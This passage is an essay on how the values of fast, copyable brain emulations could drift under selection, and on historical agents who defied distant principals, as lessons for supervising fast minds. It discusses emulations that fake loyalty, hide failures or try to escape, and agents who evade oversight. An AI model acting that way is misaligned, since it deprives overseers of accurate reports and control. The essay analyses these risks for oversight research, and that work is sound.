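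It is far from certain that minds age like this. Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, points out that old software typically fails because people stop updating it while its surroundings change, whereas Hanson blames the updates themselves. A reader quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Can you think of exceptions?* notes that muscle and liver cells also decline with age though their tasks never change, which suggests that mental decline is biological too. The same reader says neural networks do not seem to rot as hand-written programs do. Hanson has argued on Overcoming Bias that brains are better integrated than artificial software, which rots faster, and he still made the general case about large programs in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025). But the comparison between brains and software is only an analogy, and the biological explanation is at least as good.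 If that explanation is right, an emulation could stay flexible for millennia, and the five-point limit would disappear.

### How much of the forecast to believe

Hanson puts the odds that events will follow his scenario exactly at much less than one in a thousand, according to Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He does expect the analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of the futures that meet his key assumptions, and in at least 10 per cent of all futures. Sandberg also discusses the danger that each detail added to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. Ten independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, would all hold only 11 per cent of the time.

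Other critics doubt that anyone can forecast a society. Hanson cites earlier forecasters who did well, but the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Book Review*, notes that nearly all of them looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and mostly predicted simple quantities. The one project of comparable scope was a 1900 article by John Watkins, and Alexander judges only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct. The physicist Richard Jones doubts that engineers could emulate a brain, because it evolved without the tidy layers of a computer. He also doubts that social science could describe the result. Hanson, in *Age of Em Criticism*, answers that he would rather trust the experts in each field than a physicist's general scepticism. A reader on Overcoming Bias accepts the economics but not the claims about values and social life, arguing that drugs already alter how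 sociable people are and that operators could adjust an emulation far more precisely. That distinction seems right, since supply and demand apply to many kinds of agent, but friendship may depend on details of the brain that someone could edit.

The largest problem is timing. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived, so employers would need emulations as workers. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. If AI does most of the work, employers have little reason to run billions of emulations, and his forecasts of wages, growth rates and typical speed lose much of their basis. But even a hundred emulated researchers in one data centre would have the same difficulty talking to ordinary people as Hanson's emulations, and they would have no city of other fast minds around them.

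## How copying and competition would select among values

Selection can shift a population's values even if none of its members change their own, and it would work much faster on emulations than on biological humans. Among humans it takes generations, and children often reject their parents' beliefs. An operator could copy an emulation almost instantly, and the copy would start with all of the original's convictions.

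Suppose half the emulations in a city put work before friendship and the other half put friendship before work. They are all equally skilled, but the work-first emulations complain less about long hours. Operators therefore copy them slightly more often, and their numbers grow 1 per cent faster each subjective month. After n months,

ratio of work-first to friendship-first = starting ratio × 1.01ⁿ

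For work-first emulations to make up 99 per cent of the city, the ratio must rise from 1 to 99. This takes ln 99 / ln 1.01, or 462 subjective months. At s = 1,000 that is two calendar weeks.

| Starting share of work-first emulations | Subjective time to reach 99 per cent | Calendar time at s = 100 | Calendar time at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 38 years | 5 months | 14 days |
| One in a hundred | 77 years | 9 months | 28 days |
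| One in a million | 154 years | 18 months | 56 days |

Starting out rare delays a value's takeover surprisingly little. The takeover would also be easy to miss, because someone who interviewed the same emulations every year would find that none of them had changed.

In a small group, chance can outweigh such a slight advantage. If a community of 100 refilled all its places every month by random copying, as in the neutral model, an opinion that half the members held at the start and that had a 1 per cent advantage would take over only about 73 per cent of the time. In a community of 1,000, it would almost always take over.

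The two-week figure also assumes that operators make copying decisions every subjective month, which at s = 1,000 means every 44 minutes. A human committee that met once a calendar year and showed the same slight preference would need 462 years to produce the same shift. But a committee could also replace everyone with copies of one favourite in an afternoon.

### Whom employers would choose

Selection begins when somebody decides whom to scan, before any emulation runs. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. He compares the people who are copied to form these clans with billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

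Employers could shift the population's values at this stage even if they selected only for productivity. Suppose they choose the most productive 1,000 of eight billion people, and productivity has a correlation of only 0.1 with some value, such as respect for authority. If both follow bell curves, the chosen people would average more than five standard deviations above the mean in productivity and about half a standard deviation above it in respect for authority, which is higher than about 70 per cent of humanity. This shift would be present from the emulations' first day, regardless of how fast they ran.

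Hanson expects competition to favour people who are smart, conscientious, agreeable, outgoing, persistent and emotionally stable. He also expects emulations to be more likely to marry, be religious and rise early, because people who do so are more productive. They might work 12 hours of every subjective day. He doubts that they would lose any major human capacity, since minds are too complex to redesign easily. But he thinks their inclination towards art, sex or parenting might weaken.

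Most of these traits are not values, though religion and devotion to work involve them. The correlations also come from people who have bodies and raise children, so some may not hold for emulations. The claim that employers would choose a very unusual group is more plausible than any exact prediction of how its values would differ.

### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would produce superorganisms, which he defines as groups of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

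Shulman argues that an operator could save an emulation when it is rested and alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards to free the hardware. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The operator could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest. The operator could use the same procedure to test software changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery, most of which would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. All of this is easier if the copies consent, because an emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

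Shulman then argues that some people already have suitable attitudes. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this might think being replaced by a copy saved last night is no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Even an emulation who cared only about its own future copies would want them to care equally about one another, and could use the same training methods to encourage this.

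Competition would then spread these attitudes. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs, somebody can profit by making another copy, so copying continues until wages fall to roughly the cost of hardware. Even a modest productivity advantage then determines which group survives, because the more productive group can bid up the rent on computers until its rivals can't afford it. Self-concerned emulations who depended on wages could disappear far sooner than in the 1 per cent example.

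A government could forbid these practices, but its economy might quickly fall behind that of a country that allowed them. Shulman also imagines a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Self-concerned people would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from stored copies, so it might be willing to attack.

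A superorganism's values would be unusually stable, since its members would accept deletion before their values had time to change. But selection between superorganisms could still change the population's values. If an alteration raised output but carried some risk of insanity or changed values, a group that refused it would lose hardware to groups that accepted it. Shulman fears that the result could be a population with "quite inhuman values", which earlier humans and emulations would have thought worthless. On this account, the original people's values survive only where they don't put their holders at a disadvantage.

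In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) suggests that humour, dancing and art may have evolved partly because they are hard-to-fake signs of health, intelligence or good allies. An auditor who could inspect an emulation directly might certify the same qualities with less effort, and then people who spent time on such things would be at a disadvantage. In one of his scenarios, the survivors do nothing but dull, intense work. In another, emulations outsource one mental skill after another to specialised modules, until no conscious being remains. Bostrom presents these outcomes as possibilities, not predictions, to argue that past progress doesn't guarantee that evolution will continue to produce things worth having.

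### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agrees that shared values help people coordinate, but says they may bring only a modest benefit and require a lot of effort, especially in large groups. Successful organisms and organisations tend to share values much more closely on a small scale than on a large one, as a team or firm has more common purpose than a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may diverge too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. He reads Shulman as assuming that values are like a small file that an operator can install anywhere, and doubts that they separate so neatly from the rest of a mind.

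He also sees a drawback to deleting copies after short tasks. Copies who spend a long time in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that allowed only brief copies of a single master would innovate less, and it would have to choose the best all-rounder, who might be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Hanson argues that contracts and property rights can provide most of the gains. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Such agreements would favour people who accept these terms peacefully, but they would require much less selection than absolute loyalty to a group.

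Hanson has the better case about how large groups of copies would get. Shulman shows that a group of willing copies would have advantages, but not that those advantages would keep growing until a few groups run the world. Research would also suffer especially badly from the loss of specialised learning. Hanson concedes that copies of one intensely trained worker might fill a range of jobs. That would already be a large superorganism by human standards, but he sees no reason for it to keep growing.

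Size matters less for value divergence, however, and on that question the two forecasts are similar. In *The Age of Em*, temporary copies called spurs do most of the work. An operator creates them at the start of a working day and ends or retires them by the close, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a spur as forgetting part of their life rather than as death. Many people today would surely refuse to live this way. If the saving is as large as he estimates, competition would replace them with people who accept, whether or not anyone organises a superorganism.

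### The value of a single life

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) suggests that attitudes to death would change even without such selection. He argues that societies value life partly because people are expensive and laborious to replace, and that individuals value their own lives because evolution removed those who didn't. Cheap copying would weaken the first reason, which he compares to machines lowering the value of physical labour and printing lowering the value of expert knowledge. An emulation with a backup from yesterday might try something dangerous for fun, since it would risk only a day's memories. Hutter thinks people might come to accept freezing, modifying or deleting minds, as they now do with software, and that laws against experimenting on minds might never appear.

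The comparison with machines and books is weak because it concerns prices. A firm will pay less for a worker it can easily replace, but her friends won't necessarily care less about her. People don't value an identical twin less because the other twin exists. The point about backups is more convincing. Emulations with recent backups would have good reason to fear accidents less, and those who feared them less would also be more willing to make temporary copies, so selection would also favor less fear.

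This change could matter a great deal if emulations represented ordinary people. An emulation who has come to regard death as the loss of a day might recommend a risk that the person she represents, who has no backup, would never take. She could make that mistake even if she were completely honest and still fond of that person.

### Selection, variety and drift in digital cultures

Hanson returned to selection in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* on Overcoming Bias, which his list *My Culture Posts* dates to 14 July 2024. The essay concerns norms, marks of status and other parts of culture that are hard for one person to change alone. Somebody can write an unusual song alone, but a new rule about what counts as rude requires other people to follow it. Hanson argues that useful norms therefore spread mainly when whole cultures compete and some fail. He thinks this process has weakened over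 recent centuries because there are fewer distinct cultures, they face less pressure, and their norms change faster from within. He then asks how selection, variety and internal drift would differ among digital minds, relative to the faster pace of their world.

He expects selection to become much stronger, because unregulated copying would make digital minds poor. A rich culture can keep wasteful norms for a long time, but a poor one has little in reserve, so the same norms may leave it unable to survive poverty, disease or war, as happened to human communities a few centuries ago. One reader objected that a virtual world could easily prevent these. That is a fair point about disease, but an emulation must still pay for the hardware it runs on, however comfortable its virtual world is.

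Cultural variety could rise or fall. Cheaper communication, larger cities and a finer division of labour would push towards a single world culture, but the change from biological to digital workers would require many new customs, and different groups might choose different ones. The essay doesn't discuss teams, but if each newly copied team developed its own culture, as Hanson forecasts in his book, one city could contain thousands of cultures. An operator who copied a successful team would also copy its norms, so norms could compete within a city as well as between cities.

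Internal drift would continue at roughly the human rate if digital minds inherited both our reluctance to change and our admiration for people who change things. But fearful humans might control them so tightly that they could not form separate cultures. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* (12 August 2024), Hanson predicts that free digital cultures would quickly move away from human ones towards more adaptive forms, and he thinks people should accept this. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he names two attitudes that could prevent it. People who loved AIs might protect them from market forces, and people who feared them might pass laws that tie them to human culture. Hanson considers both attitudes obstacles, but someone who wanted fast minds to keep their principals' values might welcome either.

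A reader of the later post pointed out that, for a digital mind in a market, being "adaptive" means earning its owner enough profit to justify more copies. A culture could be adaptive in this sense without benefiting ordinary society, or even its own members.

Strong selection of this kind depends on free copying, wages near the cost of hardware, and employers still needing emulations as workers. A limit on copying would prevent it, as would steady funding that didn't depend on results.

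### Markets and owners

In a market, when thousands of customers each buy the cheapest good work, the values of the people who supply it become more common without anyone having to decide that they should. An owner who controls the hardware can choose directly which values spread, and may care more about obedience than output.

Caplan expects owners to choose docile people to copy. In his 2016 review on Econlib, he asks why they wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He added in a later Econlib post that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend resources on frightening them. *Caplan Debate Status* quotes him as saying that biological humans would at first control both whom they copied and the copies' circumstances. He considers this reassuring because emulations bred for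 docility would not seriously threaten humanity.

Hanson replies that the few hundred most productive people alive today are a better comparison, and that threats do not motivate them. He accepts that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people now. But men in the United States, France and Germany worked about 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850 and still resembled modern people in many ways. He adds that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning workers. The earliest scans would also destroy the brain, so unless someone killed people to scan them, the first emulations would be volunteers who expected decent treatment.

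Caplan says in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that everything depends on which people get emulated, and that no simple standard theory settles this. He is right, and the answer probably depends on how many owners there are. An owner with no competitors can afford to copy obedient people who do mediocre work. With many competitors, preferring such people would cost money, and Hanson's productive elite would have the advantage unless obedience also raised output.

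An owner could also use this power to keep values close to those of ordinary society. Shulman suggests carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations for this purpose. But an owner mostly sees behaviour, so always copying the emulations that seemed most loyal would favour both sincere ones and those that were good at seeming loyal. Docility is a particular problem in research, because a researcher chosen for never objecting may not report that the project is failing.

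### When a small research group would escape

A hundred researchers with hardware guaranteed for the whole project would escape most market selection, because they wouldn't have to outbid anyone to keep running and their sponsor wouldn't need to sell their work. This protection would weaken if the sponsor ran several teams and gave more hardware to whichever produced results fastest. It would also weaken if rival sponsors were racing one another, because a group that spent time on friendship or doubt could lose its funding to one that didn't.

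Outside competition matters less if the project is short and there is no large emulation economy. At s = 1,000, such an economy would have a thousand years to change in one calendar year. Bostrom notes that a group can be outcompeted without dying out, because it can keep its numbers while its share of the world's wealth shrinks. The researchers might therefore keep their values but lose their influence. Bostrom doubts that such a group could hold off its competitors for ever. He argues that, if competition does favour minds without the things we value, only a single decision-making power at the top of the world order could prevent this.

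Escaping selection by the owner would be harder, because the ability to copy the best researchers is one of the main reasons to use emulations. Suppose the director replaces the five least useful of the hundred with copies of the five best every subjective year. If the ranking never changed, the whole group would consist of those five people and their copies after 19 subjective years, which is one calendar week at s = 1,000. Even if the director considered only the quality of their work, the group would have lost the values of the other 95.

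To avoid this, the sponsor would have to choose the members in advance and give up the power to replace them based on results. A director who needed more workers could copy every member the same number of times without changing the mix of values. The group would still begin with whatever values are common among talented people willing to have their brains scanned. If the scan was destructive, those people would probably have unusual opinions about death.

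## Historical agents who acted far from the people they served

A sponsor who gave up the power to replace their researchers could still correct them by message, but every answer would arrive late because the researchers would be thinking so much faster. Before the telegraph, kings, merchants and popes had this problem for centuries. An official in Lima or a merchant in Java acted for people who learned what he had done months later and whose replies took months more to reach him.

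An agent far from his principals might ignore his orders because doing so would enrich him, because he knew something his principals didn't, or because he had come to want something they didn't. Only the last is value drift, and the principals often couldn't tell which reason he had.

The table shows roughly how long a letter and its reply took, and the calendar delay that would feel equally long to a mind at s = 1,000.

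| Agents | Letter and answer | Equivalent delay at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| American envoy in Mexico City, 1847 | 2 months | 1.5 hours |
| Fur traders on Hudson Bay | 1 year | 9 hours |
| British governor-general in Calcutta, about 1800 | 1 year | 9 hours |
| Spanish officials in America and the Philippines | 1–2 years | 9–18 hours |
| Dutch merchants in Java | 1.5–2 years | 13–18 hours |
| Jesuits in Beijing | 3–5 years | 1–2 days |

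At that speed, a sponsor who answered every question overnight would be about as remote as the Spanish court was from its viceroys. At s = 5, an overnight answer would take two or three subjective days, much faster than any reply these agents could get.

### Trading companies

The Dutch East India Company (VOC) ran its Asian business from Batavia (now Jakarta) for seventeen directors in the Netherlands. According to *Communication, administration and secrecy*, officials in Batavia usually saved up a year's news and sent it in two long letters, one in December and one about a month later. The directors forbade employees to trade within Asia on their own account, in some cases on pain of death. *In the shadow of the company* (Nierstrasz, 2008) explains that the directors also paid employees barely enough to live on. Employees traded anyway, and the goods in the Asian warehouses often didn't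 match the books.

The sociologist Julia Adams argued in 1996 that the directors gradually lost control of these men. According to Hill's summary of her argument in *The Agency Problem of Empire*, restrictions on agents and shipping kept private trade in check until competition from the English East India Company weakened those restrictions. For example, the VOC controlled the legal route for sending money home from Asia, so a suspiciously large sum could give an employee away. English merchants could offer him another route.

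Adams interprets the history rather than measuring theft, and the evidence that control weakened is mixed. Nierstrasz reports that several studies found corruption was no worse, in relative terms, in the eighteenth century than in the seventeenth. He attributes much of the company's decline to wars, rising military costs and a shift in demand from spices to textiles, tea and coffee.

Much of the agents' private income was also part of a bargain with their employers. Governor Falck of Ceylon said he spent about 20,000 rix-dollars of his own money a year on company business, including embassies and alms, and the VOC allowed him privileges worth about the same. Employees saw themselves as entrepreneurs who looked after the company's business along with their own. Self-interest was the main cause of their disobedience, but the directors had built their system around it.

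The English company's directors had less control and may have gained from it. Reason's *Mutiny and Bounty* (2006) summarises a study of records from 4,572 voyages by the sociologists Emily Erikson and Peter Bearman. Captains systematically disobeyed instructions and used company ships for private deals, and in doing so they explored new regions, made contacts and built a more complex trading network than the directors had planned. Erikson and Bearman conclude that imperfect control brought the company long-term gains.

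The captains pursued their own profit, but they also knew which ports were worth visiting. The directors wanted profitable trade too, so they could recognise a good result even if they had forbidden the method. If researchers came back with new ideas about what is worth wanting, their sponsor would have no shared standard for judging the result.

The Hudson's Bay Company began buying furs in northern Canada in 1670, and its ships usually called once a year. A manager there could keep the best pelts for himself and send London the rest. In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (1990), Ann Carlos and Stephen Nicholas draw on the company's letters, minutes and accounts to argue that its directors understood this danger and reduced it through employment contracts, control systems and a social structure that suited the company's aims. They thus dispute what historians have often argued,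 that slow communication left companies like these unable to control their managers. Hill adds that the directors paid high salaries so that dismissal would hurt, searched cargo in both directions, and eventually recruited almost all their employees from Orkney so that they shared a culture.

A later paper, *Managing the Manager* (Carlos and Nicholas, 1993), fitted a mathematical model of employer and manager to the company's records and estimated that the company kept its managers' self-seeking under control. This evidence is indirect, because successful theft leaves few records. Letters from the posts also describe private trade and frequent disobedience.

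Adams's case suggests that control lasts only while agents have no better option, whereas Carlos and Nicholas suggest that careful employers can maintain it across an ocean. Both could be right, because the companies were different. The Hudson's Bay Company bought mainly one kind of product in a fairly uniform region and shipped all its furs out through the same bay, while the VOC traded many goods across half of Asia. Supervising fast minds would probably be more like the VOC's task, because a sponsor can't count and grade researchers' conclusions the way a fur company can count and grade pelts.

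The Royal African Company had the further difficulty of being an agent as well as a principal. It held the English monopoly on trade with West Africa from 1672, including the trade in enslaved people. Norton (2015), in *Principal Agent Relations and the Decline of the Royal African Company*, notes that its managers knew about dishonest employees and about English rivals who broke the monopoly, but never found a good response to either. He argues that their dependence on the Crown constrained them. They justified the monopoly by pointing to the forts they maintained in Africa. The forts were useful to the English state but may not have been profitable for the company, and giving them up would have meant conceding that merchants could trade from ships alone, as the rivals did. By 1692 the company owed about £150,000, and in 1698 Parliament opened the trade to all English merchants.

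Fast researchers would probably be at the end of a similar chain. They might work for a laboratory that answers to a government, which answers to voters. Even perfectly loyal researchers might then be loyal only to the laboratory.

### Governors

Spanish officials could lawfully put off an order by replying *obedezco pero no cumplo*, "I obey but do not execute". John Leddy Phelan, in *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (a 2018 translation of a 1960 article), traces the formula to the Roman legal idea that a ruler cannot will an injustice. The official recognised the king's authority but took responsibility for delaying the order until the king knew all the facts. He had to justify himself immediately to the Council of the Indies, which governed the colonies from Spain. The Council could repeat or amend the order, and the official could then invoke the formula again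 and hope the matter would be forgotten. Each exchange of letters took one to two years, so two rounds could take up most of a term in office.

Phelan's main example comes from Mexico, where an epidemic between 1576 and 1579 killed a large part of the Indigenous population. In 1601 and 1609 the Crown ordered drastic cuts in the labour that colonists could demand from the survivors. The viceroys and the high court accepted that the workers needed relief, but suspended the orders because they expected compliance to cause famine in the cities. Phelan presents them as people who knew local conditions and had to choose between conflicting duties. But these officials also lived among colonists who depended on the labour, and the workers suffered from the delay. A councillor in Spain could not easily have told whether his officials had better information or had come to sympathise with their neighbours.

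A Not Even Past review of Alejandro Cañeque's *The King's Living Image* rejects the popular view that the formula showed disregard for the law. Phelan also thought the gap between law and practice was a necessary part of the system, because the Council's orders often contradicted one another. The formula had a clear advantage over quiet disobedience because it let the Council know about the disagreement.

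Richard Wellesley, the British governor-general in India from 1798 to 1805, had much less legal freedom. In 1784 Parliament had declared conquest in India to be against the wishes of the nation and barred governors-general from starting wars without permission unless an enemy had attacked or was preparing to. Wellesley overthrew the ruler of Mysore in 1799, took over the Carnatic and about half of Awadh in 1801, and went to war with the Maratha states in 1803. Letters took around half a year each way, so the East India Company's directors could seldom intervene in time. They objected to the expense, and in 1805 Lord Cornwallis arrived to replace him and make peace, but Britain kept most of the conquered land.

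Wellesley's principals did not all want the same thing. Henry Dundas, the minister who supervised the company, supported the war against Mysore, so Wellesley could disappoint the directors and still keep a powerful ally in London. Wellesley wanted honours, and complained bitterly when his reward was an Irish title instead of an English one. He also feared French influence in India, and Napoleon's invasion of Egypt in 1798 made that fear more plausible. Money doesn't seem to have been his main motive, since he refused £100,000 of the plunder from Mysore.

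India probably did not change his values much. He was already writing to Dundas about the danger from French officers in Indian armies when his ship stopped at the Cape, before he had seen the country. Distance allowed him to act on ambitions he had brought with him. A sponsor who saw only the outcome might have blamed value drift for what was really a poor choice of representative.

### A diplomat who ignored his recall

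In April 1847 President James Polk sent Nicholas Trist, chief clerk of the State Department, to negotiate an end to the war with Mexico. By the autumn, American troops had taken Mexico City and Polk was hoping for more territory. He also thought Trist's presence made the United States look too eager to settle, so he ordered him home. The order, dated 6 October, reached Trist on 16 November. Trist prepared to leave, then changed his mind in early December and explained why in a 65-page letter. On 2 February 1848 he signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo, in which Mexico gave up California and New Mexico and the United States paid $15 million.

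Trist believed that the Mexican politicians who were willing to make peace would soon fall from power, which Polk could not have known when he wrote the order. He gained nothing. Polk dismissed him, and Congress did not pay him for the work until 1871. He may also have acted from conscience. According to his wife's later account, at the signing he felt ashamed of what his country was taking.

Still, the treaty stayed within the terms Polk had set in April. It was mainly Polk who had changed his mind, and Trist carried out his earlier wishes. Polk was furious but sent the treaty to the Senate, which approved it 38 to 14. With fast minds, the representative's wishes would usually be the ones that had changed.

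### The Jesuits in China

Missionaries are a better comparison for researchers who volunteer out of conviction. Jesuits, members of a Catholic order, trained for many years and vowed obedience. The Jesuit Matteo Ricci, who reached China in 1582, learned classical Chinese, dressed as a Confucian scholar and sought friends among officials. He concluded that ceremonies honouring Confucius and family ancestors were civil customs, and that converts could therefore continue most of them. He also used terms from the Chinese classics for the Christian God.

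Church authorities in Rome had sent the Jesuits to convert people to Catholicism, and had no settled rule about these ceremonies. Dominican and Franciscan missionaries, who arrived in the 1630s, thought the converts were still worshipping spirits. Rome forbade the ceremonies in 1645 as a Dominican had described them, permitted them in 1656 as a Jesuit had described them, and in 1669 declared both rulings valid. The officials in Rome could not observe a Chinese funeral, so their ruling depended on which of their agents had described the ceremonies to them.

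In 1700 the Kangxi emperor confirmed, at the Jesuits' request, that the ceremonies were civil. But Pope Clement XI condemned them in 1704 and again in 1715, and Benedict XIV ended the discussion in 1742. Missionaries had to swear to obey the ban. The Church lost much of the court's goodwill over the conflict, and the next emperor outlawed Christianity in 1724.

It's hard to say whether the Jesuits had learned a fact about China or had come to care less about a point of doctrine. They saw their position as local knowledge, but the people around them may have influenced it. They moved mainly among educated officials, who tended to treat the ceremonies as marks of respect. The Dominicans worked largely among villagers in Fujian, where the same ceremonies looked more like prayers to the dead. Both groups knew China first-hand, and each came to a view that suited the people it lived with. But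 the influence of those people can't explain everything, because Niccolò Longobardo, who succeeded Ricci as head of the mission, rejected some of Ricci's terms for God.

In December 1939 the Vatican allowed Catholics to attend ceremonies for Confucius and bow before images of their ancestors, and it abolished the missionaries' oath. It reasoned that customs and ideas had changed over the centuries, so ceremonies once tied to pagan religion now had only a civil meaning. It thus adopted the Jesuits' practice without saying that they had been right in 1700, and whether the decree vindicates them is partly a moral question. A sponsor may find the delay most worrying, because the principal took almost 300 years from its first ruling to settle on an answer, and a mind at s = 1,000 would live through about 300,000 years in that time.

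### How closely these agents resemble fast minds

These agents were separated from the people they served only by geography, and everyone lived at the same speed. Most of the agents also hoped to go home and wanted a good reputation there. The Jesuits in China mostly stayed until they died, but even they regularly received new colleagues who had grown up in Europe. An isolated team of fast minds might have no home to return to and no newcomers, so its values could probably move further than those of the historical agents did.

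In other respects, the danger may be smaller than these cases suggest. Trading companies attracted men who would risk an early death for a fortune, and such people were likely to cheat wherever they worked. Volunteers for AI safety research would presumably have other motives. Many historical agents also lived among people with different customs, and some adopted their outlook. Fast minds would have no foreign hosts, and their culture might start out much closer to that of the people who sent them.

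The records don't show how often distant agents were disloyal, because governors who followed orders gave historians little to write about and successful smugglers hid the evidence. The cases do show that agents can defy their principals with little or no change in their values, as Wellesley did. An agent whose values have changed may also keep following orders for as long as they suit him, so a sponsor who monitored only obedience would learn little about value drift.

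### Pay, bonds, rotation and inquiries

Employers had some success against theft when they gave agents more to lose. The Hudson's Bay Company paid high salaries, although *Covenant Servants* (Stephen 2009) notes that it recruited almost entirely in Britain's competitive labour market, so it may have needed good pay to attract men. The Royal African Company relied more on bonds. Before an agent left England, other people publicly promised to pay a fixed sum if he cheated, often as much as ten times his annual salary. The company still failed to control its agents, and Hill mainly blames disease. Many agents died, and almost none of the survivors renewed their two- or three-year contracts, so the company could not use the prospect of a long career to control them. Bonds also depended on proof of wrongdoing, which had to come from the distant coast where the agents worked.

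Promises were cheaper but worked less well. Broyles recounts in *The Master's Measure* that in the 1680s a Hudson's Bay captain refused to swear that he would not trade privately, and gave in only when the company threatened him with immediate dismissal. Hill calls such oaths largely unreliable. The VOC's leaders were especially suspicious of employees who wanted wars, because wars brought plunder. When Governor Van Eck of Ceylon pressed for an attack on the kingdom of Kandy, his superiors in Batavia agreed only after he promised not to profit personally or prolong the fighting. Nierstrasz writes that Van Eck kept his word, yet he still received a share of the treasure from the king's palace.

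Governments used rotation and bans on local ties to keep agents from adopting the outlook of the people around them, which pay and bonds do little to prevent. The Spanish Crown gave most senior posts to career officials born in Spain, whom it could move between colonies. From the sixteenth century it also barred its judges from marrying or owning land in the districts where they served, but later kings sold exemptions to raise money. Modern foreign services usually move diplomats every few years. In the 1970s Henry Kissinger, as secretary of state, made many American diplomats take posts outside their usual region because he thought they had become too narrow.

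It is hard to know how well this protected officials' values, because governments recorded what officials did but seldom what they believed. The drawbacks are easier to see. An official who leaves after three years takes his knowledge of the place with him. According to Hill, constant turnover in the Royal African Company also prevented its agents from forming a common culture that might have kept them honest. The Hudson's Bay Company cultivated such a culture. Among fast minds, though, a common culture could shift the whole group's values together.

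Spain also inspected its officials. At the end of their terms, almost all royal appointees except the clergy faced a *residencia*, in which a judge publicly heard complaints against them. Penalties included heavy fines, confiscation of property and prison. For urgent problems, the Council could order a *visita*, a secret investigation that could begin at any time. The Marquis of Montesclaros, viceroy of Peru, compared both procedures to gusts of wind in the street that only stir up dust and make people cover their heads.

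Phelan thinks this was how the system looked to those under investigation, and that fear of an inquiry did keep officials attentive to what their superiors really wanted. He also reports that authorities in Spain often reversed or altered the sentences, which suggests that judges were biased or that defendants had friends at court. The judge could ask whether an official had broken the law, but he had no good way to discover whether the official still wanted what the king wanted. A *residencia* also began too late to prevent the harm.

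Collecting more information was not a sure remedy either. The VOC devoted significant resources to managing information from its post at Surat in India. *Information Management Across a Dispersed Geography* (Fassotte, 2022), which covers 1647 to 1650, does not find that this clearly limited misconduct.

### What the telegraph changed

In the nineteenth century, telegraph cables cut communication delays from weeks or months to hours or days. Fletcher (2012) explains in *Communicating Empire* that many historians have thought this let governments prevent mistakes they could previously only punish. Because cables reached different places at different times, researchers can compare agents who had a telegraph with agents who did not.

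In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Nicholas Anderson examined 251 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power took foreign territory by coercion. In 55 of them, or 22 per cent, people on the spot planned and carried out the seizure without permission from the capital. The share of unauthorised seizures was 8 per cent where the territory already had a telegraph station and 38 per cent where it had none.

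Cables came late in the period and reached nearby places first, so date or distance might explain the difference. Anderson controlled for both, and for other factors such as the form of government and the state's capacity to gather information. The gap shrank from 30 percentage points to 23 but remained statistically significant. Once he accounted for the telegraph, distance had no detectable effect. This suggests that the wait for an answer mattered more than distance, which is the comparison most relevant to fast minds.

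The telegraph's effect is hard to isolate, however, because governments probably built lines first to places they were already watching closely. Anderson's data also leave out seizures that failed or that the capital rejected, because these rarely appear in the records. And a governor who would once have acted alone might now ask for permission by cable and get it the next day, making the seizure authorised without changing the outcome.

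Hill studies the same question using the salaries of British colonial governors between 1864 and 1911. If London had been paying high salaries to encourage good behaviour from governors it could not watch, those salaries should have become less necessary once a telegraph cable arrived. Hill concludes that officials relied mainly on a different incentive, letting the colonies keep the gains from good government. The paper is an unfinished draft, so this result deserves less weight than Anderson's.

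In 1878, Sir Bartle Frere, the governor at the Cape, was preparing to attack the Zulu kingdom. British ministers wanted to avoid a war, but no telegraph cable yet reached South Africa. Frere and a colleague sent home false reports of a Zulu threat, and British troops invaded in January 1879. The war cost Britain £4.9 million and killed thousands of Zulus. Hill suggests that Frere may have wanted a larger colony, a reward for success, or land for local settlers. Michael Hicks Beach, the minister responsible, wrote that he could not really control Frere without a telegraph, and wasn't sure he could with one.

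Anderson's figures support that doubt. Ten of the 55 unauthorised seizures took place where there was a telegraph station. Only 9 per cent of seizures that might provoke another significant power were unauthorised, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Anderson argues that this is because leaders are less willing to accept a conquest they did not order if it could start a larger conflict. Faster messages are of limited use if the principal is willing to keep what an agent takes without permission. In 1931, for example, Japanese officers began to seize Manchuria without authorisation although the government in Tokyo could cable them, and Japan kept the territory.

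It would also be hard to give fast minds the equivalent of a telegraph. To match a telegram answered within a day, a sponsor would have to reply to a mind at s = 1,000 within 86 seconds. At s = 5, the sponsor would have almost five hours.

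## How fast small isolated communities change

A team of fast minds would have no foreign neighbours, unlike officials and merchants abroad, so its members would mostly influence one another, as people do on a remote island or in a religious settlement that avoids outsiders. Some such communities have lost practices their ancestors relied on, while others have kept practices that everyone else gave up centuries ago. These outcomes differ partly because skills, words and moral norms change in different ways.

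### How a small population can lose skills

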